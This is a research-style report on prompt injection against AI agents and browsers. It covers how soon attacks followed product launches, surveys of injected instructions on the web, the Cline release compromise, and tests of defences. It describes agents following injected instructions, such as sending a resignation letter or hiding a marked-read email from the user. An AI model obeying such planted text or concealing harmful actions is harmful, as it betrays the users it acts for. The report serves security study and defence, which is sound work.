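
Researchers published attacks on OpenAI's Atlas within days of its launch, and OpenAI kept the browser available for 292 days. Other products seem to have gone longer before a public attack, but the figures depend heavily on when the count starts and stops. Google gave Bard access to users' mail and documents on 19 September 2023 (Pinsky, 2023, *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*). Rehberger wrote on Embrace the Red that he reported his attack to Google the same day. The public learned of it up to 46 days later.

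### When the clock starts

A company may announce a product and open it to a small group months before releasing it to everyone. For most of the products here, the announcement and the first access came on the same day. Microsoft (2023) opened a preview of Bing Chat when it announced the product. Developers could use Claude's computer control the day Anthropic published *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), and US subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan could use Operator the day OpenAI published *Introducing Operator* (2025).

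ChatGPT plugins are the exception. OpenAI announced them on 23 March 2023 and began admitting people from a waitlist that day. On 12 May, it started a week-long rollout of more than 70 plugins to all paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers, according to Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything*. Rehberger's attack through a video transcript was public by 15 May, and on 19 May he posted about the theft of a user's email (reproduced in Thacker, 2023). The two attacks came 53 and 57 days after the March announcement, or 3 and 7 days after the wider rollout began.

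The choice of launch date changes the figure by 50 days, and the choice of attack by only 4. A good argument for the later date is that the attacks used the plugins VoxScript and WebPilot. Neither was among the 12 outside plugins that OpenAI listed in March, so nobody could have carried out exactly these attacks on the first day.

The earlier date is still better for comparing products, so the table below counts from the day a company first let customers use the product, even as a limited preview. People in a preview connect their real accounts, and the March list included Zapier, the plugin that gave access to Gmail. Counting from general release also produces odd results. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as an "agent mode" on 17 July 2025, and if that counted as the launch, Rehberger's attack would have come five months before it.

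### What counts as a demonstration

A demonstration here means that an instruction injected into content the product read had a visible effect on the released product. This excludes predictions, such as Willison's in April 2023, when he correctly warned about the growing number of ways to combine plugins but had not shown an attack on them. It also excludes a developer's private tests. OpenAI's testers had found prompt injections in plugins before the March announcement, so the interval from launch to the first discovery by anyone would be negative.

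A demonstration doesn't have to cause harm to count. On Embrace the Red, Rehberger described the early demonstrations, including his own, as mostly amusing and harmless. But even a joke inserted at the end of a video summary shows that a stranger's text can control the model's output. A reader interested only in the theft of private data would count the 19 May attack as the first demonstration.

Rehberger's August 2026 attack on Claude Code's auto mode would not qualify as prompt injection. Three days after writing about it, Willison accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The agent had run ordinary-looking code in an environment the attacker had arranged, so Willison renamed it a "confused environment attack". The damage to the user may be the same, but the attack could succeed even against a model that ignored every injected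 instruction.

### When the clock stops

Brave discovered a prompt injection vulnerability in Comet on 25 July 2025 and published it on 20 August. Whichever day counts as Comet's launch, measuring to publication instead of discovery adds 26 days. Little of that difference reflects the difficulty of the attack. According to Chaikin and Sahib's timeline, Brave spent those days retesting Perplexity's fixes, and on 11 August it gave the company a week's notice of publication.

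The table uses the date a demonstration was published because others can check it. The date of discovery would come closer to showing how long the product withstood attack, which is what most people want to know. But researchers often don't say when they first succeeded, and someone who intends to use a flaw has no reason to announce it.

The first demonstration on Atlas is the hardest to date. A subheading in *ChatGPT Atlas exploited with simple Google Docs tricks* (Gülen, 2025) places it on launch day, when a few words in a Google Doc changed the browser's behaviour. However, that article appeared two months later, and other outlets are less precise. ITPro wrote that researchers found serious flaws "days after" the release, and *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) places the Google Doc attacks only after the launch. LayerX's attack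 on ChatGPT's memory came within about a week, but it does not meet the definition because a forged web request saved the text there.

| Product | Launch | First public demonstration | Days | Sources for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023 | By 1 March 2023 | At most 22 | Microsoft; Willison |
| ChatGPT plugins | 23 March 2023 | By 15 May 2023 | At most 53 | OpenAI; Willison on Embrace the Red |
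| Bard extensions | 19 September 2023 | By 4 November 2023 | At most 46 | Pinsky; Willison on Embrace the Red |
| Claude computer use | 22 October 2024 | 24 October 2024 | 2 | Anthropic; Martin |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | By 17 February 2025 | At most 25 | OpenAI; Willison on Embrace the Red |
| Comet | By 25 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | At least 26 | Chaikin and Sahib |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 21 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 (uncertain) | 0 (uncertain) | Gülen |
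| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Two days after launch | 2 | PromptArmor |

"At most" marks a demonstration that Willison had linked to by the date shown but that the researcher may have published slightly earlier. Comet's interval has a lower limit because Brave was already testing the browser on 25 July. The known intervals range from 0 to 53 days, with a median of about 24.

The median does not depend on the two weakest dates. It would be the same if the first Atlas demonstration had come three weeks after launch, or if Comet had been available for months before Brave looked at it. But with only eight products, the median falls between Bing Chat and Operator, whose intervals are both upper limits, so the true median may well be lower.

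The table omits Google's Antigravity and Claude for Chrome, which earlier sections cover. The image leak in Antigravity was public by 25 November 2025, when the product was still new. If it became public less than 22 days after launch, as seems likely, including it would lower the median to 22 days. Claude for Chrome has no clear first case. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had referred to published injections against it by early 2026, and some later attacks used other browser extensions and no injected instruction.

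### Whether the intervals have shortened

The median interval between launch and first public demonstration is 46 days for the three products of 2023 and 2 days for the five later ones. With so few products, this difference is suggestive at best. If three of the eight intervals were picked at random, they would rank at least as high as the 2023 intervals between 7% and 18% of the time, depending on the launch date used for Comet. The later intervals also don't fall steadily. Operator and Comet launched after Claude's computer use, but their first demonstrations took much longer to appear.

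The difference nearly disappears under other reasonable definitions of the start and end dates. If plugins launched with the May rollout and the Bard interval ended with Rehberger's report to Google, the figures for 2023 become 22, 3 and 0 days. Researchers were evidently able to attack a new product very quickly in 2023 as well, and how soon they tell the public has changed more clearly.

The delay depends partly on whether researchers wait for a fix. Rehberger held back his Bard attack until Google confirmed a fix, which it did when he asked whether he could include the attack in a conference talk. Brave also gave Perplexity time. Researchers did not wait with the two attacks that definitely came two days after launch, against Anthropic's computer use and Cowork. Anthropic had already warned computer use users that such attacks were possible, and it had known about the flaw used against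 Cowork for months without fixing it. Researchers gain little by keeping quiet about a problem that the developer has already described in public or decided not to fix.

Delayed publication can also make a product look much safer than it was. Zenity reported its Atlas findings to OpenAI in January 2026 and presented them in August. By then, OpenAI had announced that it was closing the browser, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). If nobody else had tested Atlas, the first public demonstration would have come 288 days after launch, and users would have learned of it four days before the shutdown. Zenity published its calendar-invitation attack on Comet 132 days after reporting it.

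Access also made a large difference. On launch day, Willison started Anthropic's sample version of computer use on his own computer with a single command (*Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, 2024). Any developer with an Anthropic account could do the same. Operator was available only to American subscribers on the most expensive plan, and Rehberger mentions on Embrace the Red that he paid $200 for a month's access. The difference between 2 days for computer use and 25 for Operator may well be due more to who had access than to how well the two agents resisted attack.

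More people were also looking for prompt injection attacks. Greshake's group and Rehberger produced the first demonstrations for all the 2023 products in the table. HiddenLayer, a security company, produced the first for computer use, and at least three security companies published findings about Atlas within about a week of its launch. Having more researchers, who compete to publish first because that gets the press coverage, would shorten the intervals even if the products had become harder to attack.

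### Attacks that are older than the product

Researchers can usually build on earlier attacks. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) came with the full text of its attacks and a public collection of the demonstrations. When Google connected Bard to outside services, Rehberger first asked it to summarise videos he had prepared for earlier tests, and Bard followed the instructions in them. Using this to steal data took more work, including about ten attempts at the wording.

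Embrace the Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* describes an attack in which Rehberger reused text he had written for Claude. The Cowork demonstration relied even more on earlier work, because the flaw was already known from Claude's chat application. The two days in the table are how long PromptArmor took to show that Cowork still had that flaw.

An interval of two days between launch and the first public demonstration in 2026 may be just the time needed to rerun a public collection of old attacks, whereas 22 days in 2023 included working out that such attacks were possible at all. If a developer fixes everything in the collection before launch, researchers have to find something new, and the interval should grow. A very short interval is therefore some evidence that an old attack still works, although the researchers' own account of their method is much better evidence.

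Products inherit attacks along with code from their predecessors. OpenAI's agent was first Operator, then a mode of ChatGPT and of Atlas, and its functions have since moved to the ChatGPT desktop application and Chrome. If each of these were counted as a separate launch, one attack that worked on all of them would produce several very short intervals between launch and first demonstration, while a defence carried over from Atlas would produce several long ones. Either way, the intervals would not be independent, so they would provide less information than their number suggests.

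### Products without a published attack

Like the earlier table of data leaks, this one includes only products that somebody has publicly attacked, which makes the intervals look shorter. For a product that nobody has publicly attacked, the interval is longer than the time since launch, by an unknown amount.

Adding eight comparable products that had each gone more than 53 days without a published attack to the eight in the table would raise the median from about 24 days to more than 53. Nobody has a complete list of agents and AI browsers with their launch dates, so the real number of such products could be much larger than eight. Most of the missing products are probably small ones that no researcher has examined. The table covers well-known products from large companies, and even for those it can't be used to estimate the probability that a new one will be attacked within a month.

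Rehberger's August 2025 series covered a wider sample of products, but he worked through them as a group and published on a schedule. For a product like GitHub Copilot, which had been on the market for years, the interval between launch and first demonstration would mostly reflect when he tested it.

### What a short interval says about the developer

A public demonstration two days after launch does not prove that a developer was careless or unaware of prompt injection. When Anthropic launched Claude's computer use, it included a prominent warning in the documentation that Claude might follow commands in web pages or images against the user's wishes, and it advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. Willison quoted the warning the same day. On 25 October, in a post linking to Embrace the Red, where Rehberger had published the attack, Willison wrote that it should surprise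 nobody, but that he still found it jarring how little it took.

Computer use also had some resistance to prompt injection. In the HiddenLayer test, a user asked Claude to open a PDF and follow the set-up instructions inside. According to Martin, Claude recognised the first version of the injected instruction as dangerous and stopped. The researchers then revised the text and succeeded, all within two days of the launch, but that interval alone doesn't show that an earlier attempt failed.

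OpenAI tested plugins privately before their release, and for Atlas it trained a model to search for attacks automatically. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents this search as a way to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Nolan quotes OpenAI as saying that the model found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. A developer may therefore know of more attacks than the public does, and the date of the first public attack does not show how many the developer had already stopped.

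A short interval shows that an outsider with public knowledge and a few days could get an injected instruction past the safeguards of the product as sold. The developer could probably have found that attack before launch with little effort, and may have found it and released the product anyway. In either case the user bears the risk, which matters to anyone deciding whether to connect a mailbox in the first week.

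A long interval is even harder to interpret. It could result from strong defences, a long wait for a fix, an expensive subscription or a lack of interest. To compare how well developers prepared, researchers would have to report how many attempts and hours of work each attack took, including on products where they gave up. Zenity's account of Atlas comes closest. It describes a couple of days of failed attempts to make the agent place an order itself, which is better evidence of a working safeguard than the time between launch and a blog post.

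## Use of prompt injection outside research demonstrations

Most published attacks on AI agents are demonstrations like Zenity's, whose researchers sent a hostile calendar invitation to an account they had created themselves. Several groups have searched the public web for injected instructions that other people had put there. They found thousands, but very few were meant to steal anything.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They added results from Censys and Shodan, which search for servers and devices connected to the internet.

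The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, which they had collected from earlier work and extended with variants. Many pages quote such phrases to explain them, so two reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected them, and kept only text that served as an instruction to a machine. In Common Crawl, 12,075 of 27,860 matches passed this check. The other two services brought the total to 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages.

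In the crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found the practice at about one in 124,000 addresses and on one in 87,000 hosts. They call it widespread, which overstates these rates. The results from Censys and Shodan can't improve the estimates, because the researchers searched those services only for pages containing the phrases.

These instructions may come from far fewer people than the number of pages suggests. Just 54 templates cover 95% of the cases, and the most common one is a request for random numbers. Another template appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 affected hosts, usually once on each, and one operator or piece of software could well have put it there. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction at that time.

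About 70% of the instructions are in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as source code comments or HTTP headers (technical data that a server sends with the page). Some of the rest are in the visible part of the page but disguised, for example as text in the same colour as the background. In total, people would not see 87% of the instructions.

### Who writes the instructions

In the crawl, 80.6% of the instructions came from the site's own operator. Another 17.6% were in material that third parties had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. One of the best-known demonstrations, Brave's attack on Comet, put its instructions in a comment, a method that is rare in this collection.

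A site operator can of course be a criminal. But the aims of the instructions suggest that most operators had something else in mind:

| Apparent aim | Injected instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
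| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

The figures add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several aims. Most of the disruptive instructions ask for nonsense and are aimed mainly at the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Only 157 contain commands meant to do damage, such as deleting a database. The instructions for identifying bots often ask an AI to include a particular phrase in its reply. An employer can put one in a job advertisement to spot AI-generated applications. In 48 instructions, applicants promote themselves to automated screening systems.

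Thirteen of the 15,387 cases, fewer than one in a thousand, were attempts to extract data. Nine of these asked for the model's own developer instructions, and four asked for secrets such as access keys.

### How often models followed them

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They chose 100 instructions at random, each with different wording, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the instruction in 81 trials (1.6%).

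Compliance depended heavily on the format of the page. The models complied in 3.9% of trials when the page had been reduced to plain text, and the three smallest models in 8%. The rate fell to 1.1% with the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of it, and to 0.2% with the server's complete response. Khodayari and colleagues think the structure helps because it shows the model that the text is hidden. That is plausible, but the comparison also makes the longer formats look safer than they are, because some models could not process such long inputs, and failing to produce a summary is not the same as resisting the injection. The error rate was 20.3% for HTML and 25.8% for the complete response.

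The format also determines whether an instruction reaches the model. About half of the instructions in the collection are in HTTP headers, which only the complete response includes, so an agent that reads pages as plain text would never receive them.

GPT-5.4 and the other closed model complied in 5 of their 800 trials. In 6 trials across all the models, the model warned about the injected instruction but still followed it, for instance by switching to German. None of the models had tools, so the experiment measured changes to a summary, not the actions an agent might have taken.

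The main weakness of the study is its keyword search, which misses unfamiliar wording, most text in other languages, and instructions inside images. A website can also show its instructions only to AI agents, and a general web crawler would then receive a page without them. Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their count as a lower limit. The keyword search also affects one of their main findings, that 99% of the instructions simply tell the model to abandon its task. Many of the search phrases were of that type, so the search would mostly find such instructions even if subtler ones were common.

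### Attempts at fraud and sabotage

Google ran a similar search on several editions of Common Crawl. It used Gemini to sort the matches and then had people check them. Most of the instructions were pranks, requests about how to summarise a page, advertising, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google did not find significant numbers of the data-stealing attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

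The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no page count, so the increase could be a small number of pages.

Security companies have found more deliberate attempts. In March 2026, Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which describes 12 live cases. These included instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy running shoes or delete a database. The team rated the severity of each case by what its author seemed to want, so a page can count as "critical" even if no agent has ever obeyed it.

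One of the cases was clearly part of a fraud. A page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments contained 24 injected instructions meant to make an AI system that checks advertisements approve the page. Unit 42 presents this as the first real-world bypass of such a system, but also writes that it knows of no confirmed success against one in use, so the case is evidence only of an attempt.

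Zscaler found two prompt injection campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One was a payment scam disguised as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers raised their pages' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. This is the passive delivery that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. The effort put into the rankings makes it unlikely that the campaigns were pranks or experiments.

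Forcepoint reported ten further instructions on live pages, with aims that included financial fraud and the theft of access keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani said that an AI browser that can only summarise is low risk. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Forcepoint's findings with Google's and notes that both companies found harmless instructions as well as malicious ones. Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Forcepoint all sell security products, so they have a reason to emphasise the threat, but anyone who finds one of these pages can check its instructions.

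Ordinary businesses use a related method for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found it in "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking a button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request, part of which tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such requests from 31 companies in 14 industries.

This is a commercial use of memory poisoning. It isn't quite indirect injection, because the text arrives as the user's own message, though the user didn't write it. Users have little reason to connect a later recommendation with a button on a website. The count covers only what companies tried to plant. Finding out how many assistants saved the text, and whether it changed what anyone bought, would require a separate study.

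### An unauthorised release of Cline

At least one attack on a software project went well beyond an attempt. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up a GitHub workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. The workflow was meant to save them work, according to The Hacker News (2026), but it gave Claude far more permissions than the job required. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and an instruction injected into its title could make Claude run commands.

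In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes how an attacker could get from there to Cline's users. The workflow that read issues shared a cache of reusable files with the workflows that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who tampered with the cache could reach those workflows and steal their publishing credentials, which also allowed production releases. The two-stage Codex workflow had a comparable weakness.

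According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, and someone else found his test attack before he published it. The flaw remained open until 9 February.

On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public software registry for programmers. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) states that the only change was an added script that also installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent. Within about eight hours, Cline had released a corrected version and revoked the credential. The vulnerable workflow had already been closed to attackers for eight days, but closing it did not invalidate the stolen credential.

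The altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post that counts each download as a separate computer. The number of computers may be lower, because automated systems also download packages and one person may download the same one more than once.

Cline emphasised that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that it had delivered no malicious code, but users had received an agent with full access to their computers without agreeing to it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, records that Cline found no evidence that user data had been exposed. It also says that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection. The unauthorised release is certain, while the account of the attack's first step is a convincing reconstruction. The attacker could have used the same access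 to deliver something much worse, and Khan had warned that an attacker could send malware to millions of developers.

### Many demonstrations and few confirmed losses

Unit 42 observed in March 2026 that attacks in real use had been much milder than those researchers had demonstrated. This may be because criminals have not been very interested. Google thinks they weigh the cost of an attack against the return, and that they used to consider prompt injection exotic and AI systems too unreliable to carry out a malicious task. The lack of copied attacks in its search supports this, because anyone could have taken them from researchers' blogs.

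The Cline attack also fits this explanation. The attacker copied a researcher's work, and one issue title led to credentials worth far more than a single person's mailbox. If attackers weigh effort against return, such attacks should become more common as agents gain access to more valuable things. Google expects attempts to grow in number and sophistication.

Attacks may also be succeeding without anyone noticing. The searches covered public web pages, but many of the most damaging demonstrations started with an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. A web crawl can't find an email sent to one person, and the victim and the mail provider may not notice the attack either. By contrast, anyone could download the Cline release and compare it with the previous version. The absence of similar reports about private mailboxes is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. Microsoft's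 statement that it had no evidence of EchoLeak being used against customers is somewhat stronger evidence, since the company knew what to look for, but such a check is possible only for attacks that someone has already reported.

Defences must also explain part of the gap. Models ignored nearly all the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues tested, including many that would have spoiled the summary. However, most of those instructions were fixed texts that their writers had probably never tried on the model in question. The result is a good reason to expect crude attacks to fail, but it is weak evidence about attacks that someone has rehearsed, as Zenity did with its calendar invitation. Google describes indirect injection as a problem that developers can't solve once and then stop working on.

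Limited interest among criminals is probably the main reason that searches of the public web found few copies of published attacks, because they would have found many if criminals were using them there. For email and other private channels, it is unclear from the evidence whether attacks are absent, thefts are going undetected or defences are working. The companies that run the agents could narrow this down by publishing how many injected instructions they find in real traffic and how often an agent acts on one. Google says it can identify and neutralise threats before they affect users, but it gives no such figures.

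## Training models to resist injected instructions

Developers train models to ignore injected instructions, and they also add separate classifiers that screen what a model reads or is about to do. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule out success, so the evidence for them is attack success rates. These rates depend heavily on the test, and those published for Claude Opus 4.5 alone range from 0.5% to 63%.

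### Ranking text by authority

Role labels help only if the model has learned what to do when two labelled texts conflict. Developers teach this by training the model on conversations that contain such conflicts. For example, the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward everything to an outside address. Training rewards the model for writing the summary and treating the instruction as part of the email's content. In other examples, a user's request conflicts with a developer's rule, and the model learns to follow the rule. Researchers call this ranking of sources an instruction hierarchy, after a 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues.

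The ranking is harder to apply when the user asks the agent to do what a document says. In HiddenLayer's test of computer use, the user told Claude to follow the set-up instructions in a PDF, which also contained an instruction to delete the system's files. The user's request authorized the set-up but not the deletion. Because both instructions were in the same document, the model couldn't rank them by source and had to work out what the user would have wanted.

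In adversarial training, the developer collects texts that have misled the model and trains it to continue with the user's task when it reads them. This helps against the collected attacks but may not help against new ones.

A classifier can catch an attack that the main model misses. Some classifiers look for injected instructions in a web page or email, and others check the agent's next action and can stop it. They are trained models too, so they miss some attacks and flag some harmless content. An ordinary email from a colleague may ask the reader to forward a file. Blocking all such emails would make a mail agent useless, so developers have to let some suspicious text through.

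### OpenAI's automated attacker

Adversarial training needs a supply of new attacks. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it produced them for Atlas with a language model trained to attack the browser's agent:

1. The attacker model proposes an injected instruction meant to cause a particular harm, such as an unauthorised bank transfer.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had come across this text during a task.
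3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker model revises the text using this record and tries again, repeating the process several times before it settles on a final attack.
5. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, makes the attacker better at finding attacks.
6. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the best attacks, giving priority to those that still work.

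The record in step 3 is much more useful to an attacker than a pass or fail, because it can show where the agent's reasoning first flagged a possible attack. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over a criminal. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated tests had produced only simple failures, such as a single unwanted tool call. Its attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

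In OpenAI's example, the attacker put a malicious email in the user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working, the agent read the email and followed its injected instruction to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter, and never wrote the reply.

OpenAI trained the agent on the newly discovered attacks and gave all Atlas users the new version. It also used records of the attacks to look for improvements outside the model, such as in its monitoring. But it did not publish how often the attacks succeeded before or after the update, and did not expect ever to solve prompt injection fully. Zenity reported its own attacks on Atlas to OpenAI the following month. Unless Zenity had tested only the older version, the update left other weaknesses open.

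Outsiders can also automate the search for attacks. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that found 44 attacks on agents using four simulated web applications. Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another. The researchers had no privileged access to the agents' design, so a developer's advantage in this search may be smaller than OpenAI hopes.

### A public competition against 13 models

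The security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition, with $40,000 in prizes, to test models' resistance to injected instructions. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

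The scenarios covered coding agents, computer-use agents and agents with tools such as email. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the participant controls part of a marketing message in the inbox. The participant tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. To succeed, a participant generally had to get the agent to take the harmful action with no sign of it in the final reply. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model scored the reply.

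Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer-use agents and 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were closer to the models' safety training because the scenarios used transcripts from real coding agents.

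The requirement to hide the attack lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in its reply in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% rate. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 24% of such cases, which implies that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% figure is more relevant for harms such as sending a private file to a stranger, because a user who finds out may be able to limit the damage, but the stranger still has the file.

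Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, meaning one user request and all the tool calls the agent makes in response. Participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. The organisers also had developers switch off any classifiers that normally screen the model's input or output.

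A skilled attacker could succeed more than 0.5% of the time, because that rate is an average over everyone's attempts, including first tries by people with little experience. A small number of participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person wrote a family of nearly identical texts that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The organisers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Only 2.5% of them worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen worked on Opus, but the 44 that had originally worked on Opus succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks collected from weaker models may therefore make a stronger model look almost immune.

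The competition's results don't support Greshake and colleagues' expectation that more capable models would be easier to attack. Among the three Claude models, the most capable was the most resistant. Across all the models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same on that test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The difference probably comes from how developers train their models.

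Meta's SecAlign-70B was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, but it belonged to a group of freely available models that were generally less resistant than Claude and GPT-5. The competition didn't include the same model without this training, so the training may still have helped.

Anthropic proposed the competition, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper. The organisers gave each participant random names for the models, so favouritism is unlikely to explain Claude's results.

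### From one attempt to a thousand

If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 39% for 100 attempts and 99% for 1,000. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can easily make many attempts.

But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks work half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 5%, which would imply a 99% chance of success after 100 independent attempts. But an attacker facing a randomly chosen scenario would have at most a 10% chance, however often they tried. The competition results were similarly uneven. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results,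 and in none of the other 24.

An attacker who sees an attempt fail can change the text, so later attempts may be better than the first. A text that has worked once is also far more likely than average to work again. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again.

In measurements with repeated attempts, the attack success rate rises more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. In another Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

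The difference is larger for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that, without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. All 200 attempts evidently failed on a substantial share of the test cases.

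Whether outcomes are independent hardly matters to an attacker who sends one email to each of many people. A thousand emails with a 0.5% success rate would lead to five successes on average either way. The rate would probably be lower in practice because the sender can't see each victim's conversation, but a spammer doesn't need any particular recipient to fall for the attack.

### Published defences against adaptive attacks

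Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed collection of old attacks rather than on adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaking or prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

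Two of the defences change the prompt and leave the model as it is. Spotlighting marks untrusted content so that the model can distinguish it from the instructions it should follow. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so that the model is less likely to lose track of the request. On a standard set of agent tasks, fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%. An automated search that adapted to the defence raised the rate above 95% for both. Participants in an online competition also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

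Microsoft also uses spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Microsoft combines it with a classifier and other protections, whereas Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately. Their result is strong evidence against relying on spotlighting alone, but it doesn't show how often attacks would succeed against Microsoft's products.

The 12 defences also included models trained on earlier attacks, and none of the 12 proved robust. This is consistent with what Ye and colleagues suspected, that models learn to recognise familiar attacks. A defence can block every attack in a test collection and still do little against an attacker who knows about the defence.

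Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing time and, in some tests, full access to the model. Someone who plants instructions in a website comment usually has neither, but could practice the attack on their own copy of the product, as Zenity did with its calendar invitation. For an attacker who does this, the results from adaptive attacks are a better guide than the near-zero attack success rates originally reported.

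### Developers' figures for browser agents

In 2025, Anthropic published results from testing Claude's browser extension against an adaptive attacker, which combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The safeguards from the extension's original preview lowered this to 7.6%, and improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%. For Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The attacker and the method of counting were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the new safeguards helped against the techniques Anthropic tried.

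VentureBeat reported that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded about 31% of the time before safeguards, almost four times the rate for Opus 4.5. The increase doesn't show that the newer model was weaker, because Anthropic was now testing with a different set of 129 browser environments, and success rates should rise when a developer replaces old attacks with better ones.

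For Opus 5, released in July, the rate without safeguards was 3.7%, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). With "auto mode" on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Auto mode reviews risky actions and checks what Claude reads for injected instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the result a big deal.

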